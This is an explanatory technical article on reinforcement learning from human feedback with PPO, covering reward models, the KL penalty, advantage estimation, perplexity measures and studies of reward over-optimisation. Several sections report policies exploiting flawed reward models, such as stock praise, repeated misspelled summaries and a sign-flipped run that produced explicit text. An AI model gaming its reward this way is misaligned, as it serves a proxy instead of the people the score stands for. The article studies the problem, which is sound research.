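# Reinforcement learning from human feedback with PPO: instability, reward over-optimisation and failures in multi-turn dialogue

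## How RLHF with PPO works, and how its results are measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its replies. People compare pairs of replies, a second model learns from those comparisons to score replies, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that its replies score higher. OpenAI used RLHF for its InstructGPT models in 2022 and then for ChatGPT, which made the method widely known. The algorithm in most early systems was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which dates from 2017 and had already been used to train a system that mastered the video game Dota 2.

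PPO is no longer the only method in use. Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes several successors, including group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is popular for reasoning tasks and omits one of the networks that PPO needs. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in a survey for statisticians also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, still count PPO as an important baseline. PPO's failures still matter because many successors keep the learned score, the limit on each update, or both, and can inherit the failures those parts cause.

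### Three stages, one dialogue

In an example dialogue, a user says their basil is turning yellow and asks what to do. The assistant asks how often they water it, and the user answers that they water it every day. The transcript so far is the prompt, $x$, and the assistant's next message is the reply, $y$. A language model writes $y$ one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, giving every possible next token a probability at each position. The probability of the whole reply, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the product of the probabilities of the chosen tokens. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions, so the language model being trained is usually called the policy.

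Supervised fine-tuning comes first. People write good replies to prompts, and training raises the probability that the model assigns to each token of those replies. The result is called the supervised model, or SFT model. InstructGPT used about 10,000 examples for this stage, according to Lambert's summary. Writing ideal replies is slow and expensive, and Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two replies than to write the best one from scratch.

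So the second stage collects comparisons. Suppose the supervised model produces two replies about the basil. Reply A says that daily watering is probably too much and that the top of the soil should dry out in between. Reply B praises basil as a herb and lists eight causes of yellow leaves, with no reference to what the user has just said. An annotator prefers A. From many such choices developers train a reward model: a language model whose output layer they replace with one that produces a single number, $r(x,y)$. For each pair it minimises the loss

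$$L_{\text{reward}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Here $y_c$ is the reply the annotator chose, $y_r$ is the one they rejected, and $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, $\sigma$ of the score difference is the probability that a person prefers $y_c$. If the annotator chose A, and A scores 1.2 and B scores 0.2, that probability is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were swapped, the loss would be 1.31, and training would raise A's score relative to B's.

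The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves the loss unchanged, so a reward of 6 means nothing by itself, and scores from two separately trained reward models are not on the same scale. The formula also assumes that all annotators share one preference. Liu and colleagues note that annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the reward model before reinforcement learning begins.

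In the third stage the policy starts as a copy of the supervised model and learns to raise its score. With nothing to hold it back, it would move towards any text that the reward model happens to rate highly, including text unlike anything the annotators saw. Developers therefore keep a frozen copy of the supervised model, the reference model, and deduct a penalty for straying from it:

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

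The logarithm is positive when the policy gives the reply more probability than the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ does. Its average over replies the policy writes is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, and $\beta$ sets how much reward is subtracted for each unit. A reply that has become about 150 times more probable has a log ratio of 5, so at $\beta = 0.1$ it loses 0.5 points of reward. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part I* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), a technical report from Fudan University and ByteDance, gives two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from settling too early on a single kind of reply, and it keeps the replies near those on which the reward model was initially reliable.

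The penalty is softer than it looks. For this objective the best possible policy has a known form, which both Lambert and Liu and colleagues give:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, one extra point of reward multiplies the probability of a reply relative to other replies by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, even if the extra point is a reward model error. A perfect optimiser would exploit that error at least as thoroughly as PPO does, so not every failure of an RLHF run with PPO is caused by PPO.

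### Inside a PPO update

PPO treats each token as a separate decision. At position $t$, the state $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens written so far, and the action $a_t$ is the next token. In each training cycle, the policy writes replies to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the reference model supplies the probabilities for the penalty. Another network, the critic or value model, predicts the reward still to come at every token. A few gradient steps then update the policy and the critic, and the next cycle starts with fresh replies.

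RLHF with PPO keeps four models in memory at once: the policy, the critic, the reward model and the reference model. Training updates the policy and the critic, while the other two stay frozen. Zheng and colleagues started the policy and the reference model from the same supervised model, and the critic from the reward model. All four can be full-size language models, so memory use becomes a problem as models grow.

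The reward usually arrives only at the last token. Annotators compared finished replies and did not rate partial ones, so the reward model is trained to score finished replies, and its score is read from the final position. The KL penalty can be split by token, because the log probability of a reply is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. In the usual implementation, every token therefore receives a small deduction, and the last token also receives the reward model's score.

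Somehow that late score has to reach the earlier tokens. PPO does this through the advantage, $A_t$, an estimate of how much better token $a_t$ turned out than the critic expected. Training makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative advantage less so. The standard estimator is generalised advantage estimation (GAE):

$$A_t = \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t).$$

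In this formula, $r_t$ is the reward at token $t$, including the penalty, and $V(s_t)$ is the critic's prediction before that token. A discount factor $\gamma$ below 1 would make later rewards count for less, but RLHF implementations usually set it to 1. The prediction error $\delta_t$ is then the reward just received plus the critic's new prediction, minus its old one. The advantage is the sum of these errors from token $t$ onwards, with less weight on the more distant ones.

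For example, the critic might predict 0.8, 0.9 and 1.1 for a three-token reply before the final score comes in at 1.4. Without the KL terms, the surprises are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. With $\lambda = 0$, the first token's advantage is 0.1, which depends entirely on the critic's next prediction. With $\lambda = 1$, it is 0.6, the actual final reward minus the first prediction. With $\lambda = 0.95$, which Lambert gives as a common default, it is about 0.56.

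The parameter $\lambda$ trades bias against variance. A low value gives steady estimates that inherit the critic's systematic errors. Raising it puts more weight on the observed rewards, which makes the estimates right on average but noisy, since a good token may be in a reply that went wrong later for other reasons. At $\lambda = 0.95$, the critic's prediction error at the final token has a weight of only $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006, in the estimate for a token 100 places earlier. In a long reply, the training signal for the opening words therefore comes almost entirely from the critic.

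Given the advantages, PPO changes the policy so as to maximise

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(\rho_t, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_t\big)\Big], \qquad \rho_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's parameters, $\mathbb{E}_t$ for an average over the sampled tokens, and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ for the policy that generated the batch. The importance ratio $\rho_t$ measures how much the token's probability has changed since then. "Clip" replaces a ratio outside the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$ with the nearest end of that range, where $\varepsilon$ is often 0.2.

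Suppose the word "dry" had probability 0.10 when the policy wrote the basil reply and has 0.13 after two gradient steps, a ratio of 1.3. If its advantage is +0.5, the two terms inside the minimum are 0.65 and 0.60. PPO takes 0.60, which no longer depends on the ratio, so this term stops raising the word's probability. If the advantage is −0.5, the terms are −0.65 and −0.60. PPO takes −0.65, and the gradient still lowers the probability. Clipping therefore removes the gradient only where the policy has already moved far enough in the direction the advantage favours, and it does not reverse that move.

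Clipping compares the policy with its own version from a few steps earlier, while the KL penalty compares it with the reference model, from which the run began. A run can therefore stay within the clipping range at every update and still end up far from the reference model. Clipping has no effect at the first gradient step on a batch, because the ratio is exactly 1, so a run that takes only one step per batch never clips anything, as Lambert notes. The open-source Tülu 3 models used four update passes per batch at 8 and 70 billion parameters, but only one at 405 billion, to keep training stable.

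The critic has a loss of its own, the squared error of its predictions:

$$L_{\text{critic}}(\phi) = \mathbb{E}_t\big[(V_\phi(s_t) - \hat{R}_t)^2\big],$$

where $\phi$ stands for the critic's parameters and $\hat{R}_t$ for the total reward that followed from token $t$. The two networks depend on each other. Errors in the critic distort the advantages and so the policy, and each change in the policy alters the rewards that the critic has to predict.

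### Conversations as states and actions

In the basil example, the run ends after one reply. The policy wrote only that reply, and the earlier exchange came from a dataset. Standard RLHF works this way even on dialogue data. Lambert writes that the prompt is fixed and the reply does not determine the next prompt. The assistant's earlier question about watering was arguably the most useful part of the conversation, but this kind of run gives it no credit because it belongs to the roll-in, the conversation before the training reply.

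Training on a whole conversation requires describing it as a Markov decision process, a sequence of states and actions in which each action affects what comes next. Two descriptions are common. In the token-level view, the state is the transcript including the unfinished reply, and the action is one token. In the turn-level view, which *Iterative Policy Optimization* (Jiang, Samanta and colleagues, 2025) sets out formally, the state is the transcript up to the user's latest message, and the action is a complete reply. *ATPO* (2026), a paper on medical dialogue, combines the two by treating each reply as a large action made of single-token actions.

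In either view, the user is an unpredictable part of the environment. While the policy writes a reply, the next state is always the old text plus the token the policy has just chosen. After the reply ends, the next state also includes the user's message, which the policy does not choose. A user asked how often they water the basil might say "every day" or "no idea", or might close the window. Jiang and colleagues write this as $x_{t+1} \sim P(\cdot \mid s_t, a_t)$, where $t$ now counts turns, $x_{t+1}$ is the user's next message and $P$ is an unknown distribution. A policy therefore cannot produce a training conversation alone. It needs real users, who are rarely available during training, or simulated ones, who are hard to make realistic.

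Most of this disappears with a single turn. If the whole reply counts as one action, the problem becomes what *SeeUPO* (2026), a paper on training agents, calls a contextual bandit, with one situation, one choice, one reward and no next state. PPO implementations for language models were first developed for that setting. *Turn-PPO* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes the direct extension to several turns, which keeps the token-level code and masks the user's tokens out of the loss so that the policy does not learn to write them. The critic then has to handle two kinds of step, one that adds a single token from the policy and one that adds a whole block of the user's text.

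### Proxy, penalised and gold reward

When a paper reports a rising reward, the reward may be any of three quantities. The proxy reward, $r(x,y)$, is the reward model's score. The penalised reward, $R(x,y)$, is that score minus the KL penalty, and it is the quantity PPO maximises. The gold reward is the better measure of quality that the proxy stands in for, ideally the judgement of the people who will use the model. The table tracks an invented run with $\beta = 0.1$, with gold and proxy reward on the same scale for convenience.

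| Point in the run | Proxy reward | KL divergence | Penalised reward | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (supervised model) | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Middle | 1.8 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| End | 2.6 | 8 | 1.8 | 0.7 |

Both quantities that the training software can compute rise throughout training, while the gold reward rises and then falls below its starting value. This fall is called over-optimisation. It differs from ordinary overfitting, as Lambert explains, because the policy does get better at the proxy, on new prompts as well as old ones, but the proxy measures the wrong thing.

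The penalised reward can also diverge from the proxy. If the KL divergence had been 15 at the end, the penalised reward would have been 1.1, lower than at the start, while the reward model's score would still have been 2.6. Anyone reporting that a run finished "below the supervised model" therefore needs to state which reward fell.

Gold reward is expensive to measure, so researchers usually approximate it. A common summary is the win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge prefers the model's reply to a baseline's. How to interpret a win rate depends on the judge and the baseline. Winning 54% of comparisons against the supervised model is different from winning 54% against replies written by people. When the judge is another language model, the "gold" reward is also a proxy, although the run did not train against it.

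### Three perplexities

Rewards say little about whether a model still writes normal language, so papers also report perplexity. For a text of $T$ tokens it is

$$\text{PPL} = \exp\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(a_t \mid s_t)\Big),$$

where $p$ is the probability that some language model gives to each token. This is one divided by the typical (geometric mean) token probability. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens.

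If a gardener's own answer to the basil question is "Try watering it weekly", and each word is one token, the supervised model might give the four words probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001. The fourth root of that is 0.1, and its reciprocal, the perplexity, is 10. If the policy opens nearly every reply with the same cheerful phrase after PPO, the probability of "Try" as the first word might drop to 0.01 and that of "watering" to 0.125, while the other two stay the same. The fourth root of the product is then 0.05, and the perplexity is 20.

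This is held-out perplexity: the policy's probabilities on good replies that it did not write. But the formula needs only a model and a text, and two other pairings are in use. Self-perplexity applies the policy to its own replies. Output perplexity applies a separate, fixed language model to the policy's replies. In the invented run they might look like this:

| Measure | Model that supplies the probabilities | Text | Before PPO | After PPO |
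|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out perplexity | Policy | Gardener's reply | 10 | 20 |
| Self-perplexity | Policy | Policy's reply | 4 | 1.25 |
| Output perplexity | Separate fixed model | Policy's reply | 8 | 5 |

All three rows describe the same change. The stock phrase is ordinary English, so the outside model predicts the new replies more easily and output perplexity improves. Self-perplexity falls close to 1, the lowest possible value, because the policy now gives almost all the probability to one next word at each step. Low self-perplexity can reflect fluency, but it can equally be a sign of pattern collapse, in which a policy converges on a few reply patterns that the reward model scores too highly. Zheng and colleagues found low self-perplexity, together with longer replies, in a model that had collapsed this way. The policy has also become less likely to produce the gardener's plain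 answer.

The same split appears in real runs. In *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM*, Chang, Brantley and colleagues (2023) trained GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, to continue film reviews in a positive tone, with a sentiment classifier as the reward. PPO raised the sentiment score from 0.55 to 0.97. Held-out perplexity worsened from 35.67 to 44.92, while output perplexity improved from 6.19 to 3.17. Depending on which perplexity a paper reported, it could conclude that PPO had damaged the model's fluency or nearly doubled it.

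On a second task, summarising Reddit posts with a reward model trained on human preferences, held-out perplexity rose from 14.09 to 15.05 and output perplexity from 12.81 to 17.67. But the reward also rose, from 5.68 to 6.01, and the win rate against reference summaries that people had preferred rose from 44% to 54%, as judged by the language model Llama 2. This was a single run without human judges, but it suggests that a rise in perplexity doesn't by itself show a loss of quality, since a summary can become less predictable simply by saying more in fewer words.

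For both results, Chang and colleagues also added a term to the PPO objective that keeps training the policy on the reference texts, which directly counteracts a rise in held-out perplexity. Perplexity rose sharply when they weakened that term, and changing the KL penalty affected it much less.

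## Why a higher reward can cost fluency: early experiments with GPT-2

Held-out perplexity can rise after PPO even when training works as intended, because the objective itself trades fluency for reward. For any model trained with a KL penalty, a few lines of algebra show how much fluency is lost for a given gain in reward. Researchers measured this trade-off between 2019 and 2022, mostly on versions of GPT-2 with 117 to 774 million parameters, which are tiny by current standards.

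### The best policy under a KL penalty

For a single prompt, leaving $x$ out of the notation, the policy's average penalised reward is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_y \pi(y)\Big[r(y) - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}\Big].$$

The best policy has the form given earlier. To prove it, write that form with its normalising constant:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}, \qquad Z = \sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

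where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives $r(y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} + \beta\log Z$. With this in place of $r(y)$ in the first formula, the reference probabilities cancel:

$$J(\pi) = \beta\log Z - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is zero when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$ and positive otherwise, so $\pi^*$ is the only maximum. Statisticians call this kind of reweighting exponential tilting.

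Suppose the reference model can give only two replies to a prompt. The fluent reply has probability 0.99 and reward 0, and the odd one, perhaps a string of compliments, has probability 0.01 and reward 0.5. At $\beta = 0.5$ the odd reply's weight becomes $0.01 \times e^{1}$, or 0.027, while the fluent reply's weight stays at 0.99. After normalisation, the odd reply has a probability of about 3%. At $\beta = 0.1$ its weight is $0.01 \times e^{5}$, or 1.48, and its probability rises to 60%.

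| Policy | Probability of the odd reply | Perplexity on the fluent reply, as one token |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 1% | 1.01 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.5$ | 2.7% | 1.03 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.2$ | 11% | 1.12 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.1$ | 60% | 2.50 |
| Optimum at $\beta = 0.05$ | 99.6% | 223 |

Because $\beta$ is in an exponent, the probabilities change abruptly as it falls. Lowering $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.2 would have little effect, so a developer might not expect the next reduction to move most of the probability to the odd reply.

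If the fluent reply is what a person actually wrote, the last column is held-out perplexity. For a human reply of $T$ tokens, the general relation is

$$\frac{\text{PPL}_{\pi^*}(y)}{\text{PPL}_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\Big[\log Z - \frac{r(y)}{\beta}\Big]\Big).$$

Perplexity on that reply rises whenever its reward is below $\beta\log Z$, which is 0.09 in the example at $\beta = 0.1$. A human reply can therefore become less likely without scoring badly, because some other reply scores higher.

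Because of the $1/T$, a small rise in published perplexity can accompany a large change in what the policy usually writes. If both replies are 20 tokens long, the move from 1% to 60% raises perplexity on the fluent one by only about 5%, because the loss is averaged over 20 tokens. If the policy faces a similar choice at every token, perplexity rises by the full factor of about 2.5.

### An adaptive penalty and a reversed sign

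Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI compared PPO with this formula in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). They trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 to continue excerpts from books in a positive tone. The reward was the log odds that a classifier trained on Amazon reviews gave to "positive". They estimated the optimum by sampling many continuations from the starting model and reweighting them by $e^{r/\beta}$. After 2 million training continuations, PPO's reward was well short of the optimum for the same KL divergence, though longer training closed most of the gap. A PPO run stopped early therefore drifts further from the starting model than it needs to for the reward it reaches.

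When Ziegler and colleagues removed the KL penalty, the policy produced strings such as "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!" Two samples for the same excerpt both began this way. In their later experiments with human annotators, the penalty was part of the task definition. Annotators chose the most positive or most vividly descriptive continuation, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep the text coherent and on topic.

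A fixed $\beta$ turned out to be awkward. Runs with the same $\beta$ and different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments the team therefore fixed a target divergence and let $\beta$ adjust:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\Big(\frac{\text{KL}_t - \text{KL}_{\text{target}}}{\text{KL}_{\text{target}}},\,-0.2,\,0.2\Big), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t\,(1 + 0.1\,e_t).$$

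For the sentiment task with human annotators, the target KL divergence was 10 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms). If the policy has drifted to 15 nats, the relative error is 0.5, which clipping reduces to 0.2, and $\beta$ rises by 2%. Doubling $\beta$ at that rate takes 35 updates, so the controller can lag behind a policy that moves quickly. It also responds only to how far the policy has moved, not to whether the text has improved.

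One of the team's runs went wrong in an instructive way. While reorganising the code, someone introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. By itself this would usually produce gibberish, but the bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, and the net effect was a policy that stayed close to natural language while seeking the lowest scores. In the notation above, it maximised

$$-r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},$$

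whose optimum is the reference probability multiplied by $e^{-r/\beta}$. The instructions told annotators to rate sexually explicit continuations very low, so the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the excerpt. The researchers were asleep and found out only when training had finished. They suggested that any annotator should be able to halt a run, as workers on a Toyota assembly line can.

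Ziegler and colleagues report the run with reversed signs as an anecdote, without measurements, but comparing it with the run that had no penalty helps separate the effects of the reward and the reference model. The run without the penalty produced nonsense that scored highly, while the one with reversed signs produced coherent text that scored as badly as possible. The reward sets the direction in which the policy moves, and the reference model keeps the text looking like language. A reward check alone would have missed the nonsense, and a fluency check alone would probably have missed the reversed signs.

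### Film reviews with a tighter or looser limit

*Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing* (Ramamurthy, Sifa and colleagues, 2022) gives the fullest early measurements of the trade-off between reward and fluency. The researchers gave the 117-million-parameter GPT-2 up to 64 tokens of an IMDB film review and trained it to write 48 more in a positive tone. The reward came from a sentiment classifier, not human preferences. They used the adaptive controller with three KL targets, and also ran PPO with no KL limit. The table gives means over five random seeds, with standard deviations for the PPO runs.

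| Model | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 before training | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised on positive reviews | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO, KL target 0.02 | 0.546 ± 0.022 | 33.1 ± 0.1 |
| PPO, KL target 0.05 | 0.594 ± 0.022 | 33.8 ± 0.4 |
| PPO, KL target 0.1 | 0.602 ± 0.012 | 33.8 ± 0.2 |
| PPO, no KL limit | 0.838 ± 0.061 | 41.9 ± 1.8 |

With a limit, PPO raised sentiment a little and barely increased perplexity, which was still lower than the supervised model's. Whether PPO reduced fluency therefore depends on the baseline. Without a limit, sentiment rose far more and perplexity went up by 30%. The policy added stock praise such as "I highly recommend this movie to all!" whatever the review had said, and the number of word pairs that occurred only once in its output fell from about 47,600 to 31,200.

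The paper's "Perplexity (GPT-2)" is almost certainly the policy's perplexity on held-out text, although the label could also mean that a fixed GPT-2 scored the policy's output. In the later film-review experiment by Chang and colleagues, two of whom had worked on this study, GPT-2 without further training had a held-out perplexity of 32.6 and an output perplexity of 5.6. The 32.2 in the table is close only to the held-out figure. That experiment also confirmed the main result, since PPO again raised sentiment but worsened held-out perplexity.

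So the rise to 41.9 means that real reviews became less probable under the policy. The dataset contains both positive and negative reviews. If the perplexity figure covers both, some of this drop is a necessary result of the training, because a policy trained to be positive has to give negative reviews less probability.

Human ratings suggest that some of the loss in fluency was real. Ramamurthy and colleagues had three people rate each of 100 samples per model. Removing the KL limit raised the average sentiment rating from 3.58 to 4.36 but lowered coherence from 3.46 to 3.16, compared with 4.13 for real reviews. The drop in coherence was statistically significant, but the raters agreed only weakly. They also saw samples only from finished models, so the study could not show when in training quality began to fall. Later work did so using a simulated human judge.

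The penalty also depends on a good reference model. On two other tasks, writing a sentence from a list of words and describing table cells, the untrained model was so poor that staying close to it did harm, and the policy learned to repeat parts of its input. Using a supervised model as the reference reduced the problem.

### Fluency lost without much reward

In the film-review runs without a limit, the policy's perplexity worsened, but its reward was much higher. In another experiment in the same study, Ramamurthy and colleagues varied the discount factor $\gamma$, again with five seeds, and found that perplexity could rise with very little gain in reward.

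| Discount factor (PPO) | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.511 ± 0.023 | 35.9 ± 0.9 |
| 0.95 | 0.605 ± 0.023 | 33.5 ± 0.4 |
| 1.0 | 0.651 ± 0.050 | 41.0 ± 2.9 |

At $\gamma = 1$, perplexity was nearly as bad as with no KL limit, but the sentiment score reached only 0.65 instead of 0.84. The trade-off in the objective can't explain losing so much fluency for so small a gain in sentiment, which suggests a problem with the optimisation. With $\gamma = 0.95$, the final reward counts for only 9% of its value at the first of 48 tokens, so it does little to push the opening words away from the reference model. This presumably explains why the runs were steadier. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the reward is close to zero ten tokens from the end, and the policy learned next to nothing about sentiment.

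The result counts against the usual practice in RLHF of setting $\gamma$ to 1. Ziegler's team had done so, and Chang and colleagues later defined their value function without a discount. But the experiment used only one small model on one task, and the paper's default $\gamma$ is 0.95 in the text but 0.99 in the list of settings.

Ramamurthy and colleagues attribute much of the instability to the size of the vocabulary. GPT-2 chooses among about 50,000 tokens at each step, far more actions than most reinforcement learning algorithms were designed for. Their remedy, Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO), adds a mask to PPO. A second copy of the policy, refreshed only every few updates, assigns probabilities to the possible next tokens. NLPO keeps the smallest set whose combined probability exceeds a threshold such as 0.9, and sets the probability of every other token to zero during sampling.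 If the copy gives "film", "movie" and "story" probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.15, the policy can choose only among those three.

The evidence for NLPO on film reviews is mixed. In the discount experiment at $\gamma = 0.95$, it beat PPO on both measures, with a sentiment score of 0.637 and a perplexity of 32.7. At a KL target of 0.1, the two were practically equal, and human raters found no significant difference in coherence. Without a KL limit, NLPO's perplexity rose to 41.4, and at $\gamma = 1$ to 43.7, worse than PPO's. This is roughly as expected, since the mask is a recent copy of the policy and drifts with it. Ramamurthy and colleagues argue more strongly for NLPO based on all seven tasks in their benchmark, but the follow-up by Chang and colleagues used ordinary PPO as its baseline.

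Even a small amount of dropout, the common technique of randomly switching off parts of a network during training, also often made the training loss diverge.

### Mixing ordinary text into PPO

OpenAI ran into a related cost when it moved from GPT-2 to GPT-3. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the InstructGPT paper, found that PPO made their models worse than GPT-3 on several public benchmarks, among them reading comprehension and translation from French. They called this an "alignment tax". Their remedy, PPO-ptx, adds a term to the objective:

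$$J_{\text{ptx}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + c\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim D_{\text{pre}}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(z)\big].$$

Here $z$ is a passage from $D_{\text{pre}}$, GPT-3's original training text, and $c$ sets the strength of the new term. Training uses eight pretraining passages for every reply the policy writes. For each small batch, the software computes the gradient for PPO and the gradient for ordinary next-word prediction, multiplies the second by 27.8, and adds the two.

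The new term reduced the drop in scores on every benchmark, and on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, the model overtook GPT-3. It still trailed GPT-3 on translation and on the reading tests DROP and SQuADv2. Annotators liked the replies about as much as before. Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler remedy, a stronger KL penalty. This cut the reward substantially and never fully restored the scores on DROP and SQuADv2, whereas a suitable value of $c$ restored both with little loss of reward. Measuring the KL divergence from GPT-3 instead of the supervised model made no real difference.

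The two-reply example suggests why the KL penalty is weaker than a term that trains on real text. KL divergence is an average over what the policy writes, so a reply that the policy rarely produces adds little to it. If the policy stops producing the fluent reply altogether, the divergence is only $\log(1/0.01)$, or 4.6. At $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty is then 0.46, less than the 0.5 points of reward gained. But the log probability of the fluent reply falls without limit, and a term that trains on real text includes that log probability directly in the objective.

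Ouyang and colleagues measured benchmark scores, so their results do not establish an effect on perplexity. Perplexity was sensitive to the similar term that Chang and colleagues used, which is better evidence of such an effect. But that term trained the model on the task's reference texts instead of pretraining text, so it is a weaker test of whether general abilities survive.

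## Measuring over-optimisation with a simulated human judge

Researchers need judgements of many versions of the policy, from barely trained to trained far too long, to find the point at which further training starts making replies worse. An OpenAI team used human annotators for this in 2020 and obtained a rough curve. Two years later, another OpenAI team replaced the annotators with a large reward model, which could score as many replies as the team wanted.

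### Summaries that people stopped preferring

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, trained GPT-3-style models to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter PPO model to the posters' own 61% of the time, against 43% for a supervised model ten times the size. To find out how far they could optimise against the reward model, they ran PPO against an earlier version of it with a range of KL penalties, and asked annotators to compare each policy's summaries with the posters' own. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but stronger optimisation made them worse while the predicted preference kept rising. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's choices.

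The most heavily optimised policy was about 250 nats from the supervised model, whereas the team's final policies were 14 to 18 nats away. For a post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics, it wrote "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons", followed by complaints and a plea for help. Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a roommate's rent were worded in nearly the same way, including the misspellings. The policy had converged on one pattern that the reward model overrated, although each summary still gave the rough gist of its post.

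The final reward models had weaknesses too. When human editors improved a summary by shortening it, other people preferred the edited version about 76% of the time, but the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model scored it higher less than two-thirds of the time. In about 40% of cases, the model also gave a post's title a higher score when it was written twice instead of once.

### A reward model as the judge

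In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced the human judge with a "gold" reward model, the 6-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. It labelled 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as better. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons and kept the rest for validation. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the policies' replies with the gold model as optimisation proceeded.

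Most experiments used a policy of 1.2 billion parameters, which the researchers had first fine-tuned on InstructGPT's human-written examples. They shifted all scores so that this starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores so that one point equals one standard deviation.

They optimised each proxy with PPO and with best-of-n sampling. The PPO runs had no KL penalty, except in one set. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates $n$ replies to a prompt and the one the proxy scores highest is kept. Best-of-n doesn't train the policy, so a decline under it can't come from a critic, clipping or any other part of PPO. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which gives 5.9 nats for $n = 1{,}000$ and 10 nats for $n = 60{,}000$.

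The data include a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. With $n = 10$, a 12-million-parameter proxy chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With $n = 100$, it chose a sentence about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. With $n = 30{,}000$, it chose a description of a pothole. The gold model was also wrong here, since it gave the pothole 0.55, more than the sponge.

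The gold model is a neural network of the same family as the proxies, so it may share some of their errors. If it does, the experiment understates how far a proxy departs from human judgement. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the set-up leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want.

### Two curves and their peaks

For each method, a short formula fitted the average gold reward. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, the formulas are

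$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d).$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method and proxy. Roughly, $\alpha$ is the gain per unit of distance, and $\beta$ sets how quickly that gain shrinks.

For best-of-n, the slope is $\alpha - 2\beta d$. The gold gain peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, where the slope is zero and the gain is $\alpha^2/4\beta$. The gain falls back to zero at $d = \alpha/\beta$, which is twice the distance of the peak and four times its KL divergence.

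For reinforcement learning, the slope is $\alpha - \beta\log d - \beta$. Setting it to zero gives

$$d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d^*) = \beta d^*,$$

because at that distance the bracket in the formula equals $\beta$. The gain is used up where $\log d = \alpha/\beta$, at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta}$. That is always $e$, or about 2.7, times the distance of the peak, and about 7.4 times its KL divergence.

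With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.4$, the curve looks like this:

| Distance $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Gold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.45 |
| 4.5 (peak) | 20 | 1.79 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.35 |
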